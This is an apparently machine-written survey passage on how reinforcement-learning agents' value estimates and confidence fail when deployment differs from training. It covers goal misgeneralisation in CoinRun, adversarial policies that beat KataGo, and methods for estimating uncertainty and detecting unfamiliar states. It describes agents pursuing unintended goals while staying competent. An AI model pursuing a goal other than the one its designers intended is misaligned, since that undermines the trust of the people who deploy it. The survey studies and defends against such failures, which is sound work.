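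More data alone has not solved the harder tasks. *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable* (2025) tested offline methods on datasets up to 1,000 times larger than usual, and many of the methods stopped improving well below the best possible performance. The paper attributes this mainly to long horizons, meaning many steps between a choice and its result. One reason may be that, as in the stairs example, each step back towards the mailroom passes on the errors of later estimates. Methods that shortened the horizon, for example by learning from several steps of recorded reward at a time, improved much more as data increased.

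Shortening the horizon, however, can remove information the agent needs to compare policies. *Horizon Reduction as Information Loss in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that an agent trained only on fixed-length segments may be unable to distinguish the best policy from a worse one, even with unlimited data. If the delivery robot judged two corridors by their first 20 steps, both would earn a reward of 0, even though one leads to a locked door at step 40.

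Offline agents may need other improvements more than they need better value estimates. Park and colleagues tested different combinations of methods while varying the amount and quality of data, and found that how an agent turned values into a policy often mattered more than how it learned the values. In one simulated running task, two ways of deriving a policy from the same kind of value estimates scored 78 and 131. They also found that agents often chose well in states like those in the data, but lost most of their performance in new states they met after training. Training on broad data reduced this loss, even when the recorded behaviour was poor.

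Pessimism about actions offers little protection in unfamiliar states. The guarantee for conservative Q-learning (CQL) covers only states in the dataset, so CQL could stop a robot trained on records from Building A from overestimating the value of taking the stairs in a lobby it knows. The guarantee doesn't cover the values the same network would produce in front of the glass doors in Building B, where every action is unfamiliar.

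## How confidence fails when deployment differs from training

The glass doors in Building B are new to the delivery robot, but its value estimates can also be wrong when everything it sees is familiar. Its actions may have different effects than before, or something that used to signal a reward may no longer do so. These changes often occur together, but they affect value estimates in different ways.

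### New states, new dynamics and broken cues

In a new state, the network's value estimate depends on which familiar states it treats as similar. If it treats a glass door as open corridor, the estimate may stay near 0.95 while the robot drives into the glass, but the estimate may be too low if it treats the door as a wall. The training error is the same in both cases because the robot never visited this state during training.

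*New dynamics* means that the same action in the same state has different effects. Suppose a trip includes ten turns and each turn succeeds 99% of the time. The robot then completes 0.99¹⁰, or about 90%, of its trips. Cleaners later coat the floor with a clear polish that is invisible to the camera. Each turn now succeeds 95% of the time, and the completion rate falls to 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. The critic receives the same images as before, so its estimate stays at 0.90. A detector of unfamiliar images would also miss the change. Comparing predicted and actual movements, as Conlon and colleagues' surprise index does, could reveal it once the robot began to slide.

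A *broken cue* is a feature that predicted reward in training and no longer does. Suppose every recipient in Building A sits beside a blue partition, and the critic has learned to give high values near blue partitions. In Building B, the blue partitions surround the photocopiers. The critic now overestimates the value of being near a photocopier and underestimates the value of being beside a recipient's desk. The robot arms that kept reaching for the alphabet soup in Fei and colleagues' test had probably learned such a cue.

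### The coin in CoinRun

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) deliberately made a cue unreliable in the video game CoinRun. The agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Reaching the coin earns a reward of 10, the only reward in the game, and ends the episode. A program generates the levels, which vary too much for the agent to succeed by memorising a sequence of moves.

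The researchers trained agents with PPO on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. They then tested them on levels where the coin was in a random reachable place. The agents still handled the obstacles competently, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

Langosco and colleagues call this *goal misgeneralisation*: an agent keeps its skills in new conditions but appears to pursue a different goal from the one its designers rewarded. They distinguish it from a failure of capability, in which the agent dies or gets stuck. The reward function correctly rewarded only reaching the coin. But in training, reaching the coin always meant reaching the right-hand end, so the agent would have earned the same reward by pursuing either goal.

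The researchers tested what the critic had learned by comparing its values for 950 images from different stages of the levels, with and without a visible coin. The average value was much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference at any stage. So after an agent runs past the coin, its value estimate can still rise as the agent approaches a wall with no reward beside it.

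When the researchers made the end wall permeable, the critic's value estimate was highest just before the wall and fell once the agent had passed it. If the actor had been following the critic, it would have stopped at the wall or gone back, but it went through and kept moving right in all 114 cases where it reached the wall. The critic had apparently learned to value being at the wall, while the actor had learned to move right.

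PPO uses the critic to train the actor, but the actor then chooses actions without it. This matters to anyone who wants to use a critic's output as a measure of confidence. In CoinRun, the critic was wrong about where the reward was, and its values also didn't match where the agent was going. Even a critic with perfect values might not have stopped the actor from running past the coin.

It can be hard to predict which cue an agent will learn. In another experiment, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a red diagonal line and a yellow gem. It went for the gem in 89% of 102 trials, following the colour rather than the shape. A designer who wanted the agent to look for lines would have seen no problem during training.

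### KataGo's misjudged positions

In the board game Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid, and each tries to control more of the board. KataGo, a Go program, plays far better than any human under ordinary conditions. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained opponents that beat KataGo by exploiting positions it misjudges.

KataGo's neural network has two main outputs. The *policy head* suggests moves, and the *value head* estimates the chance of winning from the current position. KataGo learned by playing against itself (*self-play*), and the value head was trained to predict whether the player won each game. Because the target was 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, the best possible prediction is the probability of beating another copy of KataGo. The value head learned to estimate this probability from the positions that tend to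 arise in self-play.

Wang and colleagues trained each adversary in games against a fixed copy of KataGo, using only the adversary's moves as training data. Their first adversary exploited the end of the game, which comes when both players pass. The computer rules give a player no points for an empty area that also borders enemy stones. KataGo, playing without looking ahead, passed while some of the adversary's stones were still inside its territory. The adversary then passed too and won on points.

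KataGo lost 247 of 250 such games. After its final move in every game, its value head put its chance of winning above 99.5%. These win probabilities have a Brier score of about 0.98, close to the worst possible score of 1. On average, KataGo also predicted a win by about 135 points one move before losing by 86. The adversary's value head gave the adversary a 98.6% chance of winning, close to the actual 98.8%. A neural network can therefore judge these positions accurately if it has trained on them.

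The researchers then stopped KataGo from passing too early and trained a second adversary. It starts by placing a small group of stones that looks doomed. KataGo surrounds the group with a ring of its own stones, and the adversary slowly surrounds the ring from outside and captures it, which usually decides the game. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at over 99% for most of the game, often until one move before it lost the ring. In one game, its estimate was above 90% before move 10. It could have saved the ring as late as move 189, with a move that a person who had played for only a few months might have found.

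The adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo, which was playing at a strength well above the best human players. Even a well-calibrated player sometimes loses after forecasting a 99% chance of winning, so a few such defeats picked from thousands of games would have been unsurprising, but luck can't explain confident forecasts before so many losses. The adversary wasn't a strong player in general, since it lost to amateurs and ranked at about novice level on a public Go server.

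Wang and colleagues also tested whether the ring itself caused the error. In one position they built by hand and another from a real game, they broke the ring by changing the colour of one or two stones. This barely affected the score and didn't change the best move or the fate of any group. Many versions of KataGo still evaluated the original and altered boards very differently. This is better evidence that the ring caused the error than the games alone provide, because almost everything about the adversary's play in those games was unusual.

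### Why self-play left the gap

KataGo's developer explained in a comment on *Beyond the Board*, a post about later attempts to repair the program, that self-play explores ordinary fights between large groups reasonably well but rarely produces rings. The network therefore has too little data to learn how to judge rings, and what it learns from other large groups doesn't carry over well enough. Rings also come in a huge number of variants, with different sizes, empty points inside and states of the surrounding groups.

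Self-play may also have hidden the error. The opponent's replies are part of KataGo's environment, so a new opponent brings new dynamics as well as new states. A copy of KataGo that misjudges rings is unlikely to play a hundred moves preparing to capture one. When two such copies play each other, a player with a surrounded ring might well go on to win, so a high value would be accurate there but badly wrong against an opponent that has learned to make the capture.

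### How far more search helped

KataGo normally searches ahead before it moves, trying out sequences of moves and applying the value head to the resulting positions. If a sequence reaches the capture, the search can correct the value head's mistake. Otherwise, the search depends on the same mistaken estimates. Researchers measure the amount of search in *visits*, roughly the number of positions the program considers before a move.

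The adversary's win rate against KataGo fell from 97.3% at 4,096 visits to 82% at one million and 72% at ten million. The last two figures come from 50 games each, so the true rate at ten million visits could be from about 58% to 83%. With that many visits, KataGo needs more than an hour per move even on an expensive home computer.

A Go expert on the team also chose ten positions in which KataGo, searching with 1,600 visits, had missed its last chance to win. With 5,000 visits it found a winning move in two of them, with 50,000 in five and with 500,000 in eight. More search improved its judgement in these positions, but after training against opponents that searched more, the adversary won with traps that took longer to close, on average 8.4 moves before the capture instead of 6.4. The researchers also gave KataGo a billion visits for each of five positions from games it had lost at a million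 visits, and it still chose a losing move in all five.

### Training on the misjudged positions

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began setting up 0.08% of its self-play games with a ring already under attack. By May 2023, the original adversary won none of 50 games against a new KataGo network that used 32 visits, and 119 of 2,050 against the same network without search. But when Wang and colleagues trained the adversary further against the new network, it won 47% of 400 games at 4,096 visits, again by capturing rings.

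Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three more thorough repairs and trained new adversaries against each.

| Repair | How it worked | Win rate of a new adversary |
|---|---|---|
| More training on chosen positions | KataGo's developers continued the training and added new kinds of ring | 65% at 4,096 visits against the December 2023 network; 56% at 65,536 visits against the May 2024 network, using a different adversary |
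| Repeated attack and defence | KataGo and an adversary took turns to train against each other for nine rounds | 42% at 65,536 visits |
| A different kind of network | A vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly, replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which builds up from neighbouring points | 78% at 65,536 visits |

The repairs made KataGo harder to beat. The adversary that won 65% of games against the December 2023 network won only 27% when KataGo used 65,536 visits, according to *Beyond the Board*, the research group FAR AI's own article on the work. After the nine rounds of attack and defence, another adversary won 81% of games when KataGo used 512 visits, but only 4% at 4,096 visits. Training that adversary took less than 5% of the computing used to train the repaired program.

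Replacing KataGo's network with a vision transformer tested whether the type of network was to blame, since a network like KataGo's, which builds up from neighbouring points, might have trouble recognising a large ring. The transformer had learned only from its own self-play, yet it had the same weakness. Even the original adversary, which had never played against it, beat it in 2.5% of games at 512 visits. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play itself is the cause. They also note that a hybrid of the two network types, tested in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024), was more robust on a set of ring positions but still vulnerable.

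KataGo also has a weakness that doesn't involve rings. In the "gift" attack, it needlessly lets the adversary capture two stones because it expects to capture one back, but a rule against repeating earlier board positions forbids the recapture. KataGo's developer explains that similar shapes are fairly common in ordinary games, where the rule seldom matters and the gift is harmless. When the developer changed the rule, the network's predictions for these positions stayed the same. The network had learned to treat the shape as safe, and the adversary found the rare case where it wasn't. This adversary won 91% of games at 512 visits, though additional search fixed this weakness more easily than the one involving rings.

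In the nine-round experiment, training defences against known attacks took relatively little computing, while training the adversaries took 18 times as much. The hard part is therefore finding enough different failures to train on.

These win rates are for networks from May 2024 or earlier, and KataGo's training site lists strong new ones from March and April 2026. People still report winning this way. 凤凰网's *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式：“装弱智”* (2026) reports that the former world champion Ke Jie said in an August 2026 livestream that humans could now beat top Go programs by "playing dumb", even after giving them a nine-stone head start. His remark was not a test, but it agrees with an earlier game in which a Go expert on Wang and colleagues' team gave a KataGo program nine stones on a public server and beat it using the ring strategy without a computer's help. In ordinary play, the program has the advantage.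 The world's top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, won a three-game match against KataGo in July 2026, but with a two-stone head start, according to 이 (2026), in *'인간이 AI 이겼다' 신진서, 카타고에 역전 우승…공식 2점 접바둑 첫 2연승*.

### How common such errors are

The adversaries' training rewarded them for beating KataGo, so it steered them towards positions that KataGo misjudged. Their win rates prove that an opponent can reliably cause KataGo to make severe errors, but they don't show how often KataGo is wrong in games against people who are simply trying to play well.

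Suppose a misjudged ring of stones decides one ordinary game in 10,000, and KataGo's forecast in that game is 98 percentage points too high. This would add only about 0.01 percentage points to its average calibration error, and an evaluator who watched 1,000 ordinary games would have about a 90% chance of seeing no such game. Against the adversary, nearly every game includes a misjudged ring. The same value head could therefore look almost perfectly calibrated in ordinary games even if its forecasts against the adversary were almost completely wrong.

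Available evidence suggests the error is rare in ordinary play. Many enthusiasts and professionals have played against KataGo and used it to analyse games since its release in 2019, but Wang and colleagues know of nobody who exploited these weaknesses before their work. This evidence doesn't provide a measured error rate, and the rate can change. After the researchers published their method, other people used it to beat several strong Go programs.

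Two other programs that beat top human players share KataGo's weakness. Without further training, the ring adversary won 6.1% of 132 games against Leela Zero and 3.5% of 142 against ELF OpenGo. But all three programs learned by similar methods, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable.

CoinRun's test levels provide a different kind of evidence from adversarial tests, because the coin was placed at random and no opponent was searching for the agent's worst mistakes. But the researchers had deliberately put the coin at the right-hand end of every training level. How often an agent meets a misleading cue in practice depends on how many such coincidences its training contains and how many of them no longer hold in deployment.

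### More varied training

Langosco and colleagues removed much of the problem in CoinRun by training new agents with the coin in a random place in some of the levels. With random coins in just 2% of levels, agents were much less likely to miss the coin and run to the end, and higher percentages helped more. The experiment measured where the agents went, so it doesn't show whether their critics' values also became accurate.

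A little variety in training isn't always enough. In one of the same paper's maze experiments, the agent was trained to find a piece of cheese that was always in the top right-hand corner. When the researchers instead placed the cheese at random within a small region around the corner during training, the agent still tended to head for the corner in tests. It stopped relying on location only when the region was quite large.

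In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) trained agents on three similar maze games and varied the share of levels in which the intended goal and its stand-in called for different behaviour, for example because the cheese was away from the corner. In two of the games, agents trained on a random mix of levels pursued the wrong goal unless such levels made up about 10% of the mix. In the third, 1% was enough. The 2% figure from CoinRun therefore does not hold across games.

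The paper also explains why rare levels may have too little effect on training. Suppose returns range from 0 to 1, and the cheese is away from the corner in 1% of levels. An agent that always goes to the corner loses at most 0.01 in average return by doing so. Training that stops within 0.01 of the best possible average can therefore produce that agent. Rare states likewise have little effect on a critic's training error.

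One remedy is to train more often on levels where the agent has high *regret*, which is the difference between the best achievable return and the agent's own. An agent that runs to the corner has no regret when the cheese is there and high regret when it isn't, so a method that picks high-regret levels will train it more often with the cheese elsewhere. Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved that an ideal version of this method prevents goal misgeneralisation for any mixture of the available levels. Practical versions usually needed fewer of the rare levels than random selection did. In the cheese game, all of them worked when such levels made up 1% of the original mix.

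Calculating regret, however, requires knowing the best return a level allows. When the researchers supplied the exact value, their most flexible method worked in all three games, even when only one level in 100,000 distinguished the two goals. In practice, the method has to estimate this value, for example from the agent's highest return so far on that level. This failed in a game where the agent collects keys to open chests. High returns were hard to reach by chance in the levels that mattered, so the estimates of the best return were too low. The agent's poor results then looked close to the best possible, and the method did worse than random selection.

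If no level in the original mix separates the two goals, a method that only replays existing levels can't add any. A method that edits levels can create such levels, but only if its edits include the right kind of change. The approach also needs a correct reward in the unusual levels. Both conditions are easy to meet in a maze game, where a program can move the cheese and check whether the agent reached it. A company that trains its delivery robot in a simulator can likewise add glass doors and slippery floors, but only if somebody has thought of them or the simulator can generate them automatically.

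## How an agent can estimate that a situation is unfamiliar

A value estimate alone doesn't show how much experience it is based on. The delivery robot's estimate for the freight lift was about 75% both after two trips and after 200, and a neural network doesn't store a count of visits that would distinguish the two cases.

Some critics predict a whole distribution of returns instead of an average. The spread of that distribution should represent chance in the environment, so it does not measure how much experience the agent has, and it can be wrong even about chance. *When Can Learned Uncertainty Be Trusted?* (Prasad, 2026) checked such critics by restarting simplified Atari games from the same state and playing on 2,000 times for each action. In some states of the game Breakout, the agent had already lost the ball and every continuation had the same return, but the critic still predicted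 a wide range of returns.

The agent therefore needs a separate estimate of its epistemic uncertainty. Pessimistic offline methods can use the same estimate to set their penalties.

### Ensembles of value networks

An *ensemble* is a group of K networks that learn the same task from different random starting weights. Each network takes a state and an action and returns a value μ_k. The agent uses the mean of these values, μ̄, as its value estimate, and their variance as its epistemic uncertainty:

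u = (1/K) Σ_k (μ_k − μ̄)²

Training should bring all the networks' outputs towards the same value in familiar states, but in unfamiliar states the starting weights still affect the outputs, so the networks should disagree. The table gives invented values for five networks that predict the robot's chance of success.

| Situation | Five estimates | Mean | Variance | True success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
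| Familiar corridor | 0.94, 0.95, 0.95, 0.95, 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.00004 | 0.95 |
| Lift with new controls | 0.40, 0.60, 0.70, 0.85, 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.037 | 0.50 |
| Glass door | 0.93, 0.94, 0.95, 0.96, 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.0002 | 0.30 |

At the lift, the networks disagree, which warns the robot. At the glass door, their estimates have a standard deviation of only 0.014, even though the mean is 0.65 too high. All five networks have the same design and learned from the same trips, none of which passed a glass door, so they all mistake glass for open corridor. Using fifty such networks instead of five would probably not make them disagree more.

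*Deep Epistemic Value Functions for Optimistic Exploration* (Diaz-Bone, Bagatella and colleagues, 2026) shows this failure in a simple test. Ten networks fitted to clusters of points on a curve barely disagreed in the gaps between clusters, where they had no data. Prasad's critics provide related evidence from three games. When checked in the simulator, 95%, 100% and 95% of a single critic's strongest predictions about how two actions differed in risk were wrong. Averaging five critics trained on the same data lowered these figures only to 81%, 98% and 57%.

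One remedy is to add a different fixed random function to each network's output. During training, each network learns to cancel its random function where there are data, but elsewhere the random functions keep the outputs different. When Diaz-Bone and colleagues used small random neural networks as the added functions, these were almost straight lines, and the disagreement between outputs still collapsed. When they used random sums of waves, the disagreement grew with distance from the data.

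A state's value also depends on later states, so its uncertainty should include theirs. A familiar corridor that leads to an unfamiliar lift should have an uncertain value. Diaz-Bone and colleagues found that ordinary TD learning turned the random functions into noise in the training targets. When they learned the reward and the random part separately, the uncertainty estimates identified rarely visited states better in a simulated pole-balancing task, and tracked the actual value errors more closely.

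Running many networks takes a lot of computation. In *Universal Value-Function Uncertainties*, Zanger, Weltevrede and Oren (2025) replaced the ensemble with one network trained to match a fixed random network, and used the remaining error as the uncertainty estimate. This method performed as well as large ensembles in their offline tests. They also proved that for infinitely wide networks this error equals an ensemble's variance, which suggests that the single-network method may miss the same unfamiliar situations that an ensemble misses.

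### Dropout

*Dropout* gets several estimates from a single network by randomly switching off some of its units on each run. The agent passes the same state and action through the network K times, then takes the mean and variance as it would for an ensemble. *Beyond Penalization* (2026), for example, uses 20 runs and switches off each unit with probability 0.1.

Dropout typically fails because the variance reflects the network's structure more than the amount of data. Suppose a value of 0.95 is the sum of equal contributions from 100 units. If each unit drops out with probability 0.1, and the others are scaled up to compensate, the estimates have a standard deviation of about 0.03. The standard deviation is the same after 100 training trips as after 100,000 if the final weights are the same. The runs also stay close to one another. *Risk and Anomaly Identification for Distribution Network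 Optimal Operation* (2026) explains that dropout varies a single solution, while an ensemble can contain several quite different ones, so it combines the two methods.

### Deep kernel methods and evidential networks

*Deep kernel learning* measures distance from past experience. A neural network first converts the state into a short list of numbers. A statistical model called a Gaussian process then compares this list with a set of learned reference points, and returns a mean and a variance for each action. With a single reference point, a starting variance of 1 and no noise, the variance is

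1 − exp(−d²/ℓ²)

where d is the distance to the reference point and ℓ sets how far its influence extends. The variance is 0.01 at a distance of 0.1ℓ and 0.98 at 2ℓ.

This works only if the network places unfamiliar states far from familiar ones. If it converts a glass door and an open corridor into almost the same list of numbers, the distance between them is small, so the variance is small too. The basic method also gives only one variance, which mixes epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty.

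An *evidential network* estimates how much evidence supports its prediction. In the version called a posterior network, a second component estimates how common similar states were in training and converts the result into an evidence count n. The agent then averages the network's prediction with a fixed prior value:

value = (n_prior × prior value + n × prediction) / (n_prior + n)

Suppose the prior value is 0, its weight n_prior is 1 and the network predicts 0.95. The combined value is 0.94 when n = 99, but falls to 0.09, with high uncertainty, when n = 0.1. If the component wrongly treats a glass door as a common sight, n is large and the robot gets no warning.

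Other evidential networks output the evidence directly. In *Echoes of Socratic Doubt* (Stutts, Erricolo and colleagues, 2024), the network outputs v, α and β, which give an epistemic variance of β/(v(α − 1)). Here v represents the amount of evidence, so doubling it halves the variance. This estimate needs only one run of the network, but v is itself a prediction, and training barely constrains it in states the agent never visited. *Epistemic Deep Learning* (2025) notes that the uncertainty estimated by evidential methods often doesn't fall as data accumulate.

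### How the four methods compare

In 2022, Charpentier, Senanayake and colleagues, in *Disentangling Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty in Reinforcement Learning*, added each method to DQN and set four criteria:

- Epistemic uncertainty should fall as the agent trains for longer in one environment.
- During training, an agent that explores according to its epistemic uncertainty should need less experience than one that explores according to its aleatoric uncertainty.
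- After training, epistemic uncertainty should be higher in very different environments.
- After training, choosing actions according to epistemic uncertainty should also work better in altered environments.

One study compared four methods of estimating uncertainty (dropout, an ensemble, deep kernel learning and a posterior network) on three small simulated tasks: balancing a pole on a cart, swinging up a jointed arm and landing a spacecraft. Only the posterior network's epistemic uncertainty fell during training. For all three methods that separate epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty, exploring according to epistemic uncertainty worked better than the alternative. To create unfamiliar states, the researchers replaced the agent's observations with pure noise. Deep kernel learning and the posterior network detected the noise very well, while dropout and the ensemble did poorly. All four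 methods had difficulty when the researchers disturbed the agent's actions.

Pure noise is easy for a distance-based method to detect because it looks like nothing in the training data. A glass door may be harder to detect because it can look much like an open corridor. Later results also differ from the 2022 ranking. In *probly* (2026), a comparison of image classifiers, ensembles were among the better methods for detecting unfamiliar images, and the posterior network was among the worst. Image classification isn't reinforcement learning, but given this reversal, it's risky to choose a method from either ranking without testing it on the task at hand.

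### Checking what happens next

All four methods use only the state and the proposed action, so they would miss the cleaners' clear floor polish, which changes where the robot ends up but not its camera image.

Prashant, Easwaran and colleagues (2025), in *Guaranteeing Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Deep RL via Transition Estimation*, built a detector that checks each new state after the agent has acted. It works in three steps:

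1. In the training environment, they train five *conditional variational autoencoders*. Each one compresses the next state into a short code and rebuilds it, with the current state as context. It learns to rebuild next states accurately if they often follow the current one.
2. They run the agent for more steps in the same environment, record the *reconstruction errors* (the mean squared differences between the real and rebuilt states), and choose a threshold from them.
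3. In deployment, they calculate the five errors after every step. If none is below the threshold, the detector raises an alarm.

They then considered how this check can agree or disagree with a measure of value uncertainty. The table gives examples for the delivery robot.

| Value uncertainty | Transition | Example | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Unlikely | The robot enters a strange lobby and its wheels slip | Unfamiliar |
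| High | Likely | The robot moves normally down a known corridor towards a strange lift | Familiar so far, but trouble may lie ahead |
| Low | Unlikely | The robot slips on a polished floor that looks ordinary | Unfamiliar |
| Low | Likely | The robot moves normally down a known corridor | Familiar |

An agent can be certain of its value estimate even after its environment has changed. For example, a robot may have driven down a corridor a thousand times before the floor was polished. All its value networks still predict a value of 0.90, because they were trained on the old floor. Their variance measures only how well the training data determined the value on that floor. If the robot makes a transition that was unlikely on the old floor, such as a slip, that is evidence that the floor has changed. But a slip can also be a rare accident on an unchanged floor, so one slip is weaker evidence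 than ten.

An agent's value estimate can be wrong even when its uncertainty is low and the transition is likely. Prashant and colleagues assume that the reward for reaching a given state stays the same. If the company stops accepting parcels at one desk, the robot's movements there will still look normal, but its value estimate will be wrong. The check also comes after the action, so it can't stop the robot from driving into a glass door.

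Prashant and colleagues tested the detector in four simulated environments, with 2,000 episodes in each, half of them unaltered. Its overall AUROC ranged from 0.759 to 0.875 and was higher than that of the four alternatives in every environment. But when the environment was unchanged and the task was to detect rarely visited, unpredictable states, a method based on dropout did better in one environment (0.823 versus 0.797) and about equally well in another.

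A newer comparison also favours detectors that check predictions against what actually happened. Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026), in *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning*, tested 15 detectors in six environments, with ten separately trained agents in each. The main results cover four faults: noisy sensors, sensors that cut out, a sudden shift in all readings, and an actuator that sticks. An ensemble of models that predict the next state had an AUROC of 0.864 when the score was how much the models disagreed, which doesn't take the real next state into account. A single model had an AUROC of 0.911 when the score was its prediction error. Their own detector, ACTI, compares a model that predicts forwards with one that predicts backwards, and had an AUROC of 0.958. A version with only the forward model did about as well and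 raised alarms sooner, so they recommend that version. Most of the measured improvement came from averaging the score over 20 steps.

These figures compare each faulty step with the same step of a fault-free episode, because many detectors' scores rise during ordinary episodes. In *OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026), an earlier benchmark on the spacecraft task, this correction lowered one detector's AUROC from 0.901 to 0.539. Some faults were hard for every detector. The best AUROC was 0.697 when observations arrived late, since an old observation still looks normal, and 0.636 when the physics changed for only one of the four actions.

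### What conformal prediction promises

A detector needs a threshold, and *conformal prediction* is a way to choose one with a known rate of false alarms. Suppose the robot records the errors for 99 familiar transitions that it did not use to train the model, and sorts them from smallest to largest. It sets the threshold at the 95th. If the next transition is also familiar, its error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined order. It exceeds the threshold only if it takes one of the last five, so the chance of a false alarm is 5%. In general, with n recorded errors and a target rate of α, the threshold is the error in place

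⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉

where the brackets mean rounding up. The guarantee holds even if the model is poor, and whatever the distribution of errors.

The method requires the recorded errors and the new one to be *exchangeable*, which means that every ordering is equally probable. Independent draws from one fixed distribution meet this condition. Successive steps of an episode generally don't, because a robot that slips at one step is more likely to slip at the next. Stutts and colleagues list this lack of independence among the difficulties of applying such methods to reinforcement learning. An engineer can reduce the problem by recording only the largest error from each episode. If 20 familiar episodes are exchangeable with the next one, and the threshold is the largest of their 20 errors, the chance of a false alarm in the next episode is at most 1 in 21.

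The guaranteed false-alarm rate is also an average. A detector with a 5% false-alarm rate could have a rate of 2% in corridors and 32% in lifts, if 90% of steps take place in corridors and the rest in lifts. And since the threshold comes only from familiar transitions, the guarantee doesn't cover how many unfamiliar ones the detector will catch. A detector that ignored its input and raised an alarm at random on 5% of steps would have the same false-alarm rate.

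Mittag and colleagues set their thresholds at the 95th percentile of scores from fault-free episodes, which is close to the conformal rule.

| Detector | Alarms on fault-free steps | False alarms if the threshold must catch 95% of faulty steps |
|---|---|---|
| ACTI | 5.0% | 12.8% |
| Prediction error of one model | 5.0% | 24.0% |
| Ensemble disagreement | 4.9% | 34.5% |
| Divergence of nearby trajectories | 5.0% | 82.9% |

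Prashant and colleagues claim a guaranteed detection rate of 1 − δ, where the user chooses δ. They set the threshold so that a share δ of the errors on familiar steps falls below it. With δ = 0.05, about 95% of familiar errors are above the threshold. Errors on unfamiliar steps will exceed it at least as often only if they tend to be at least as large as familiar ones, which conformal prediction doesn't guarantee. With a single autoencoder, the same threshold would also raise a false alarm on about 95% of familiar steps. Requiring all five errors to reach the threshold reduces false alarms, but it can also reduce detections.

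### Calibrated world models

A robot that plans with a world model needs reliable probabilities for what will happen next, as well as a warning when something odd has happened. *Calibrated Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Kuleshov and colleagues, 2019) defines a world model as calibrated if the next states it gives an 80% probability occur 80% of the time. For continuous quantities such as position, a 90% interval should contain the real outcome 90% of the time.

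The method adds a recalibration step to ordinary training. The agent trains its world model on some of the transitions it collects and uses the rest to fit a *recalibrator*, a function that adjusts the model's predicted probabilities to match observed frequencies. The agent then plans with the corrected model, collects more data and repeats the process. On a simulated running robot, the method matched the best earlier results with half as much experience.

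Suppose the delivery robot's model predicts that a command will move it 1 metre, with a standard deviation of 5 centimetres. In Building A, the real standard deviation is 8 centimetres, so the model's 90% intervals contain only 70% of outcomes. The recalibrator widens them to 0.87 to 1.13 metres so that they contain 90%. On the polished floor in Building B, the same command moves the robot only 0.80 metres on average, again with a standard deviation of 8 centimetres, and the widened intervals contain about 20% of outcomes.

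The recalibrator fails here because it learned how often the model was right in Building A. Its only input is the model's predicted probability, which is the same on both floors. Malik and colleagues also assume, in their definition of calibration, that all transitions come from one distribution. Reserving some of the training data protects against overfitting, but the reserved trips also took place in Building A.

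Recalibration also does not add information that the original forecast lacked. Prasad fitted the increasing function that best mapped a critic's predicted differences in risk to the real ones. In a test environment with known risks, the corrected critic still identified 98–99% of the real differences. In the simplified Atari games, the only correction that reduced the false predictions shrank the strongest of them to between 12% and 22% of their original size, and the corrected critic identified no real differences. It passed the calibration check because its predicted differences were now too small to refute.

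New data would help with the polished floor because the error there is consistent. Malik and colleagues' procedure would correct the robot's intervals once enough of its training and calibration data came from Building B, but the robot would have to make its first trips there with intervals that are wrong four times in five.

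## Predicting failure during a task and deciding what to do

A detector of unfamiliar images can raise false alarms and miss real failures. It may raise an alarm when the delivery robot enters a corridor with new wallpaper, even though the driving is as easy as ever, and it may miss a parcel slipping from the robot's grip in a familiar corridor. The robot model in *RoboSeed* still completed 94.92% of its tasks under changed lighting, so stopping it whenever the lights changed would have interrupted about 19 successful attempts for every failure.

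Agia (2026) notes in *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* that a difference in what a robot observes may not lead to failure. Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues (2026) point out in *VLA-FAIL* that a robot can also fail in a scene that looks normal, because its successive plans contradict each other. To decide whether to let an attempt continue, an owner therefore needs to predict how it will end.

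### Reading a robot's hidden states

Much of the recent work on such forecasts concerns vision-language-action (VLA) models. A VLA model computes each movement from a long list of internal numbers, its *hidden state*. SAFE, a detector that Gu, Ju and colleagues introduced in 2025, uses these numbers to predict failure:

1. Researchers run the VLA model many times, save its hidden state at every step, and label each attempt as a success or a failure.
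2. They train a small network to turn each hidden state into a failure score. Every step of a failed attempt counts as an example of failure, including the steps before anything went wrong.
3. They calculate the scores for a separate set of successful attempts and use conformal prediction to set a threshold that varies over the attempt. The user chooses the share of successful attempts that may cross it.
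4. During a new attempt, the detector raises an alarm when the score crosses the threshold.

The VLA model itself stays the same. The limit on false alarms holds only if new successful attempts resemble those that set the threshold.

### Learning from the next forecast

SAFE learns from final outcomes, much as a Monte Carlo method does. Francis-Meretzki and colleagues instead used temporal-difference learning, relying on the link between value and success probability.

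Their largest set of experiments used ten long household tasks from the LIBERO benchmark, with 50 attempts at each. They trained the predictor on 210 attempts at seven of the tasks, and tested it on the other 140 attempts at those tasks and all 150 attempts at the three unseen ones. They repeated this with 21 random seeds, which changed the choice of unseen tasks. They also used recorded attempts by two real robot arms, a WidowX and a Franka.

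The table compares the recurrent version of SAFE, which keeps a memory of earlier steps, with the same network trained by temporal differences. The figures are sequential Brier scores, so lower is better. The last column is the approximate score, p(1 − p), of a constant forecast equal to the robot's overall success rate, p.

| VLA model and tasks | SAFE, seen | TD, seen | SAFE, unseen | TD, unseen | Constant |
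|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, LIBERO | 0.204 | 0.197 | 0.255 | 0.218 | 0.25 |
| UniVLA, LIBERO | 0.124 | 0.064 | 0.162 | 0.100 | 0.09 |
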